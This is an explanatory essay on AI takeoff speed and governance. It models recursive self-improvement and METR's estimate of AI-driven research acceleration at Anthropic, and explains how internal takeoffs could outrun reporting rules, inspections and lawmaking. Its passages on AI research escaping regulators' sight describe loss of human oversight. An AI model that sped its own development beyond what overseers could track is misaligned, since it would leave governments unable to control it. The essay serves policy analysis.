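# How takeoff speed changes which AI governance levers keep their force

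## What are takeoff speed and a governance lever?

In AI research, takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches humans at most intellectual work to AI that far exceeds them. Guesses about how long it will take range from minutes to centuries. Its length matters to governments because the laws, agreements and inspections they use to influence AI developers take time to arrange.

Suppose a parliament wants every new AI model to pass an outside safety test before it goes on sale. Passing the law takes two years, and finding and training the testers takes another year. If a takeoff starts on the day a minister introduces the bill and lasts ten years, the testers are at work for seven of those years and can block models that fail. If the takeoff lasts six months, it ends while the bill is still in committee. The testers start work two and a half years later, when the systems that worried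 the minister already exist.

### Measuring the speed

The simplest way to measure takeoff speed is by elapsed time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities substantially exceed human ones in virtually every field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives his scale as decades to centuries for a slow takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord used almost the same start and finish, but called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. Much of the apparent disagreement about takeoff speed comes from such differences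 in labels. For example, Bostrom's scale counts both an eight-month and a three-year takeoff as moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord's counts the first as fast and the second as slow.

The measured length of takeoff also depends on the chosen start and end points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, measures takeoff from when AI can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Takeoff ends when AI outperforms the best people by twice as much as they outperform a typical professional, across nearly all intellectual work. AI will probably master coding before most other intellectual work, so this early starting point makes takeoff longer for the same events.

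Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the economy instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano reasoned that AI able to speed up research modestly will come before AI that speeds it up dramatically, and that people will use the weaker systems in the meantime. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained. Skipping that stage would be more unusual still. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times that number. It found two, both before 3000 BC, when the estimates are very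 rough.

A weakness of the economic measure is that steady technical progress can show up as a jump. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, raised this problem, and a reply, apparently Christiano's own, worked through a simple case. In it, AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, which, with a little growth in human output, also doubled the economy. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow.

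AI output tripling each year is the borderline between a slow and a fast takeoff. If it grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of the world economy begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by only an eighth in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

The case leaves out complementarity, the extra output people and AI produce together beyond what each would produce alone. Complementarity makes AI's contribution show up earlier, and the two sides of the exchange disagreed about how much of it to expect. The reply put the chance of a fast takeoff on this definition at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent in 2018, with nearly all of it in scenarios close to the borderline. A finance ministry therefore can't count on its growth figures to warn it of a takeoff.

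Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure the rate of progress by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, a field makes in each calendar year. Cotra applies this measure to physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the classic fast view, physical technology barely changes while AI systems improve one another for some months, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or even days. On the slow view, the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will only make research somewhat faster, or keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. Cotra suspects that people who argue about AI risk really disagree about takeoff speed, far more than about when AI will reach human level.

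The speed of AI research can also be expressed as a multiple of today's pace, which regulators can compare with the time a law takes to pass. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, so a law that needs two years to pass takes effect twenty years' worth of progress after it was drafted.

From here on, a slow takeoff lasts more than five years, a moderate one lasts one to five years, and a fast one lasts less than a year. These cut-offs are conventions, and a takeoff of eleven months would differ little from one of thirteen. They suit the subject because a major law rarely gets from proposal to enforcement within a year but often does within five. A takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate could fall into any of these categories, and one that Christiano would call slow could easily be moderate here.

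None of the three is a fringe possibility. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped develop the AI Futures Project model, gave a 30 percent chance that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. The model's figures were 26 and 43 percent, which Lifland raised based on his own judgement. Many of the model's inputs are also guesses, so the numbers are best read as one informed person's estimates.

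### What speed leaves out

Two takeoffs of equal length can put a government in very different positions, depending largely on where they happen. In an internal takeoff, AI systems that a company uses internally before selling them do the main work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers are the first to use the systems relevant to speeding up AI research, and that a large part of that research could be automated without outsiders noticing. When a takeoff happens through products on sale, customers find the faults, journalists write about them, and companies often fix them.

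*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that what a company does internally with its best systems this year decides which products are released next year, and when. The paper also describes a grey zone between "research", which current rules tend to exempt, and "deployment", which they cover. A system used daily inside a company can fall into that zone and escape the rules altogether.

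An internal takeoff could go a long way before its effects appeared in the economy, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after its invention, has its own pace. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when businesses have worked it into their products and routines; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between them can be very long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

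AI is much easier to adopt in AI research than in a factory or a hospital. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. A developer needs no licence or new machinery to have a new system write its code, and competition gives it a strong reason to hurry. A hospital may have to satisfy a regulator, settle who is liable for mistakes, and retrain its staff to use the same system. The developer could therefore go through several generations of AI while the hospital is still introducing one.

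People disagree about how far AI progress in laboratories can get ahead of its effects on the economy. Software reaches users faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Yet a study of the Danish labour market that Sarma and colleagues cite found minimal effects through early 2024. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that laboratories and the economy will move together, since companies will sell each improvement as it comes. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think laboratories could move ahead of the economy, at least until AI systems can remove the obstacles to their own adoption. If they are right, a labour ministry could not rely on employment figures to judge how fast AI is advancing.

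What drives the takeoff also matters. Developers can improve AI with more and better compute, the hardware and processing time they use to develop and run their systems. They can also improve the software, which includes data, algorithms, code and research methods. They can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas a better chip requires manufacturing and construction that take years. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on software when they discuss an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build still better ones, would drive this acceleration.

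Cotra's slow view is based on the opposite assumption, that the loop starts only once machines have also automated the physical side of AI. Outsiders would then see signs in the physical world before AI could replace every scientist. The distinction between the two routes isn't sharp, however. Lifland thinks even a year might be long enough for automated hardware production to make a substantial difference.

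Takeoff speed also matters because it affects how many developers are near the front. If a company leads its nearest rival by six months, that lead is only a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the leader finishes before the rival begins. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that a slow takeoff would tend to leave many developers in play, because rivals would have time to catch up and the leaders would probably license copies of their systems. They were not sure that this would be good overall, but they expected it to keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and make the outcome less sensitive to the failure of any single system. A government can easily find a single leading company on its own soil, but would find it hard to do without that company. With ten companies in four countries, each company has less power, but no single government can reach them all.

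Cotton-Barratt and Ord had other reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers would have time to work knowing what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also match or exceed concern about climate change, and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Those multiples are guesses, and the argument assumes that public alarm leads to useful work.

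People doing technical safety research now should plan for a fast takeoff, because if one happens, few others will have time to contribute and early work will matter most. But people choosing an overall strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices may change how likely it is. The same applies to governments, since a rule that slows AI research or a subsidy that speeds it up changes takeoff speed, and the usefulness of every other rule depends on that speed.

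### The levers

A governance lever is a way for a government or other body to change what AI developers do. Every lever works through something developers need or fear, and levers differ in how long they take to set up and how long they then keep working.

Market access rules set conditions for selling a product in a territory. A company that wants European customers has to comply with the EU's AI Act wherever its offices are. If maintaining one version of a product is cheaper than maintaining two, the company may follow the European rules everywhere. This spread of EU rules beyond the EU is known as the Brussels effect.

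Compute controls act on the hardware. A government can restrict who may buy advanced chips, as the United States does with its export controls, or it can set requirements for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of the data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular computing jobs.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause. Courts act after the harm is done, but the prospect of a large bill or of being refused insurance is supposed to make developers careful beforehand.

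Technical standards are detailed written specifications for tasks such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its files from theft. Committees of experts draft them, and often many of the members come from industry. Following a standard is usually voluntary until a law, a court or a large customer requires it.

Treaties bind states, and each state must impose the agreed limits on the developers within its borders. Governments that suspect one another of cheating will want a way to check compliance, so Chan and colleagues call for work on verification alongside any negotiations. They also propose smaller steps, such as an arrangement for countries to share reports of AI incidents.

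Some rules apply to what developers do inside their companies before they sell anything. A government could require a company to report regularly how much of its research is automated, or to get an outside evaluation before it uses a new system internally. It could also station auditors in the building. Chan and colleagues compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. The most direct rule on their list would limit how much a developer may increase its systems' capabilities within a given period.

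## How fast is AI development speeding up, and how much faster could it get?

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI wrote a few percent of the code that staff approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also quote a broader figure from the company, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. But a company can automate much of its work without improving its models much faster, if the remaining work limits the pace.

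### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and runs many copies of it as extra researchers. The copies find a way to train models with less computing power, and the company uses this method to build a better system. The new system can do tasks the old one couldn't and costs less to run, so the company can run more copies on the same hardware and find the next improvement sooner.

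Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, which is the same kind of loop. But people still had to do most of that work, so each better chip sped up only part of the process. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run enough AI to match the work of twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has the hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, every day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate, which assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

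Progress would rise by much less than the headcount, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries come first. The pace of progress therefore depends on whether the staff grows fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research labour.

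Chan and colleagues work out what r implies once AI does all the research. They model the growth of software quality, A, as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research labour, λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The ratio λ/β is r. They assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last for as long as r stays above 1.

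Chan and colleagues take r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. From there, the second doubling would take three and a half months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as it does today.

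If a government waited for full automation before drafting a law, those 17 months might well pass before the law took effect. That period has not started yet, because people still do essential parts of the research. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation over the next few years and consider full automation within that time a serious possibility, but not a certainty.

Their calculation also assumes no shortage of compute or data and holds λ and β constant. Taken literally, it produces infinite progress less than two months after the ninth doubling, so it must become inaccurate at some point. Economists have tested models of this type only against growth of a few percent a year.

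The estimates of r are shaky too. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent credible interval, the range that Ho and Whitfill think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. The average λ is 1.40, which implies that doubling the research staff multiplies the pace by 2.6. That looks too high, because duplicated work should make the pace less than double. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. Other errors would make the estimates of r too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

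### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that the loop has begun to matter comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

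METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. If a law takes two years to pass, then at 1.9 times the old pace, models improve as much in that time as they used to in nearly four years.

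The old pace was already fast, because nearly all of METR's baseline falls after an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress in the best models sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Not every acceleration should be credited to automation, since a new method sped up progress in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research.

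When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure is probably more useful to a regulator concerned with the whole industry, though one who fears an internal takeoff at a single company has more reason to look at the higher figure.

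Much of the evidence that progress is speeding up comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a simpler account, in which progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That account fails once the internal models are included, but a jump combined with faster growth might fit. dprkay, a LessWrong user, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the points quite well. The difference between a jump and faster growth matters for forecasts because a one-off jump gives no reason to expect another.

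METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

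Anthropic's public statements had lagged behind its private ones. In August the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

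### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, though doubling may sound modest for a company that has automated so much of its coding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from two sources of AI progress, better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and the overall pace of progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast as before, because it has to supply its old half plus the whole increase. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and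 AI's share in it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, with software progress depending on the square root of each. Doubling software progress without extra compute then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy discoveries sooner than usual, so the increase in labour now has to be larger still, and Cotra settles on about ten times.

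A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Thomas Kwa made an earlier and far more cautious estimate in a July post in METR's *Notes*, inferring a gain of more than twofold from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. Kwa counted only the effect of coding tools, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but the gap between them shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

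If the industry-wide figure of 1.4 is more accurate, the same steps give only about a threefold labour gain, before the allowance for used-up discoveries. The argument can also support either side. Cotra warns in her subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But overall progress has only doubled in speed, so if researchers really have become ten times as productive, other constraints are already absorbing most of the gain.

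OpenAI's figures fit this picture. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running agents, and those at the 90th percentile over $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about four times its human labour. By Cotra's square-root rule, that would double the pace of software progress and raise the overall pace by about half.

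In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these because research has many potential bottlenecks. By its own measurements, it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

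### What could hold progress back

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so the case for a bottleneck has to rest on public evidence.

The most serious potential bottleneck is compute for experiments. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers may need bigger experiments as their models grow. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. But developers can already predict some large-scale results from very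 small models, and a large AI workforce might learn to do this better. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

The estimates of r could also be too high if they attribute to labour progress that came from compute. Suppose that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and that both grew at the same rate in the years Ho and Whitfill studied. If their method attributed all the progress to labour, r for labour alone would be half their estimate, or 0.6 to 0.95 instead of 1.2 to 1.9. Progress could still accelerate as companies bought more hardware, but outsiders can see those purchases and governments can restrict them.

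Training time is one constraint on faster progress. The longest runs now take three months or more, and if progress were ten times faster, three months would bring as much of it as two and a half years do today. Developers can work around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go. Data is another constraint, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed, but this works less well in biology, where feedback is slower and less reliable.

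Physical experiments set a harder limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Greater intelligence helps an agent choose what to test but does not shorten the test. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This is partly because Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, whereas a clever scientist can sometimes design a faster experiment. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work. It therefore applies more to new drugs and materials than to AI research, where the nearest equivalent is a long training run.

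Some parts of research may resist automation. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI at Anthropic could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. If AI can carry out research ideas but rarely produces good ones, human judgement will limit the pace however much of the rest is automated. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

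Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that benchmarks reflect real work at all. A common measure of AI ability is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system can complete with a given chance of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google, including figures OpenAI published in November. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

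This is a fair challenge to METR's estimate, which also relies on well-specified tasks. METR itself has found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes one popular benchmark's tests. But a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the growth rate, so the challenge undermines METR's conclusion only if the gap is widening, as Naam says it is.

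Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

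Most of this is compatible with METR's findings. Anthropic could double its pace of AI development while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to adapt. Governments would then have far longer to regulate the use of AI than its development. The argument is weaker for an internal takeoff, because AI companies can adopt their own systems almost at once. Kapoor and colleagues' case for a slower pace then depends mainly on open-ended research remaining hard to automate.

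### Telling the views apart

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement in a year. If the loop compounds, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, perhaps to three or four times the old rate. If 2026 brought a one-off gain, the pace should stay near double or fall as discoveries become harder. The index may not measure progress well by then, since Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. The length of everyday research tasks that models can complete would be a useful check. If it rose as steeply as it has on benchmarks, that would be strong evidence against Naam's view.

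Whether compute is the bottleneck depends on how large experiments have to be to give reliable results. Companies could show this by publishing how the size of their experiments has changed as their models grew, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Evaluators with access like METR's could watch for major advances in model training that AI makes without human help. If those became routine, one of the best reasons to expect a slow takeoff would no longer hold.

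Testing Kapoor and colleagues' view requires evidence from outside the AI companies. Faster drug approvals or a sharp rise in factory productivity would refute it, but faster progress in mathematics or cybersecurity wouldn't, because answers in those fields are often easy to check. A government that waited for those signs could miss a takeoff inside the companies altogether, and the companies hold most of the figures that would reveal one.

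## What makes a lever lose its force when progress speeds up?

A governance lever can change what an AI developer does only if several conditions all hold. Officials have to see what the developer is doing, decide on a response, and have the powers and staff to carry it out. The developer must also need something the government can withhold, or fear something it can impose.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. This lever was quick to set up because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. But according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to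 block a release, so a company that ignored it would face little consequence under the order itself. And because the order concerns releases, it would hardly affect a takeoff driven by models that a company uses only internally.

### How a takeoff breaks the chain

In an internal takeoff, regulators first lose the ability to see what developers are doing. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. Even good reports go out of date. If a developer reports every six months and progress is ten times faster than before, the latest report can be missing what would once have been five years of progress. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring reporting delays separately from the time institutions take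 to respond. This makes sense for software too, because more frequent reports won't help a committee that meets once a quarter.

Technology doesn't much shorten the time people need to make decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

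Official calendars are just as hard to compress. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be one reason a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would advance as much during 15 days' notice as it previously did in five months.

Acting usually takes longest. A minister can decide in an afternoon to inspect data centres, but the inspections need a statute, a budget, and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Chan and colleagues warn that a government that starts building safeguards only after dangerous capabilities appear will probably finish too late, because new laws, institutions and physical defences can each take years.

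A takeoff can also remove the developer's reason to comply. AI researchers have influence now because companies compete to employ them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They say researchers should do this soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI does the research. Customers could also lose influence if a developer decided that finishing first mattered more than a few months of lost sales.

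How speed affects a threat depends on how soon the government can carry it out. A fine that arrives in two years barely deters a developer that expects to be far ahead of everyone in six months. But if progress is ten times faster, a two-week halt at a data centre deprives the developer of as much progress as twenty weeks would have brought at the old pace, and perhaps of its lead. A government that could order such a halt immediately would have more influence in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

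### The cost of delay

If AI progresses at a constant s times the old pace and a rule takes time L to arrive, developers make as much progress in the meantime as they would have made in s × L at the old pace. The EU's AI Act took about 3.3 years from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. At twice the old pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, developers would make 6.6 years' worth of old-pace progress during that delay. At ten times the old pace, they would make 33 years' worth. The full delay was longer, since the Act's first duties applied only after it entered into force.

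During a takeoff, the pace of progress would probably keep rising. If it rose exponentially from 1 to 10 times the old pace over 18 months, it would be 10^(t/18) times the old pace after t months. Total progress over the period would be 18 × (10 − 1) / ln 10, or about 70 months' worth at the old pace, with 17 of those in the first nine months and 53 in the second nine. If a rule took nine months instead of eighteen, about a quarter as much progress would therefore happen before it was in place.

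Starting early helps almost as much. If a government begins an 18-month process a year before progress accelerates, only the last six months overlap with the acceleration. The rule arrives after 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace, instead of 70.

The shape of the acceleration matters too. In Chan and colleagues' estimate, AI does all the research and reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months, which implies only about 40 months' worth of progress on the way. The pace stays fairly low for longer and then climbs steeply. The first year or so brings about 18 months' worth of progress and ends with AI advancing at about three times today's pace. The next five months bring more progress than the first year. A cautious government could watch for a year, conclude that it was coping, and then run out of time within a few months.

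AI might also speed up governments. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use it in policymaking, and it could plausibly draft rules or summarise evidence much faster than officials do. But if AI halves the time it takes to make a rule while progress becomes ten times as fast, five times as much progress will happen before the rule is finished. Governments are also slow to adopt these tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public.

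These sums measure how much progress happens before a lever takes effect, not how dangerous that progress is. Five years' worth of progress might bring only better translation and cheaper customer service, while one month's worth might include the first model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The sums also can't show whether a rule would have been a good one if it had arrived promptly. They are useful for comparing levers, since far less progress happens during a three-month delay than during a three-year one, whatever that progress contains.

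### Levers that wear out

A lever can arrive too late, or it can stop working once it is in place because developers find a way round it, rivals replace what it restricts, or nobody needs what it controls any more. Each lever has a set-up time, from the first proposal to the first effect on developers, and an erosion time, which is how long it keeps working after that.

A slow takeoff gives a government time to build new levers, but it also gives developers and rivals time to defeat old ones. For example, a lever might take three years to set up and then last four. If a government proposes it on the first day of a ten-year takeoff, it works from the end of year three to the end of year seven. A two-year takeoff ends before the lever starts working. If the lever has just started working when the takeoff begins, it covers four years of the ten-year takeoff but all of the two-year one.

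Whether an existing lever benefits from faster progress depends on what weakens it. If a rival country has to build factories and train engineers to replace the goods a government withholds, faster software progress may not help it much, and a lever that would have lost its force over four years still takes close to four years to lose it. But if better software weakens the lever, the lever loses its force sooner. At ten times the old pace, four years of software progress takes less than five months.

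*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case of this second sort. Some rules base a developer's duties to manage risk on how much computing went into training its model. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing while it answers questions, which a training threshold does not count. They discovered this through ordinary research, and automated research would presumably find other methods that the threshold misses sooner.

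### Knowing too little, then changing too little

David Collingridge described much of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but that nobody can yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

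In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company facing the dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 it feared that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself. But it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, and it thought a detailed law would probably miss the worst of them. So it instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. After its Mythos Preview model showed in 2026 how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models.

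Amodei worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. He still advises against writing rules now for dangers that have not emerged, though he supports laying the foundations for a quicker response. This is reasonable if a law can pass after a danger becomes clear but before it becomes unmanageable. A takeoff shortens that interval but does not speed up lawmaking. Anthropic, Amodei's company, would also be subject to any resulting rules, so its view of the right time to act is not neutral.

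Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible and introducing them gradually, so that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct. This could work quite well in a slow takeoff, but a fast one could be over before a regulator had learned much from the first mistakes.

Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, put more of the blame on legal institutions. Technology was speeding up while the law, if anything, was slowing down, with gridlocked legislatures, outdated regulations, and courts that took years. As a result, some problems fell under obsolete rules and others under none. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem, and it would exist even if lawmakers knew exactly what they wanted. Faster procedures would help with it but do little about Collingridge's dilemma, which calls for better information and for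 technology that people can still change.

Most experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. One respondent objected that regulatory lag was "an old argument and not universally true". That seems right for very general laws. Fraud committed with a new AI system is still fraud, so a prosecutor doesn't need a new statute to bring a case. Regulatory lag is much worse for rules that have to name a particular technology, test or threshold.

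### Would a faster takeoff provoke faster action?

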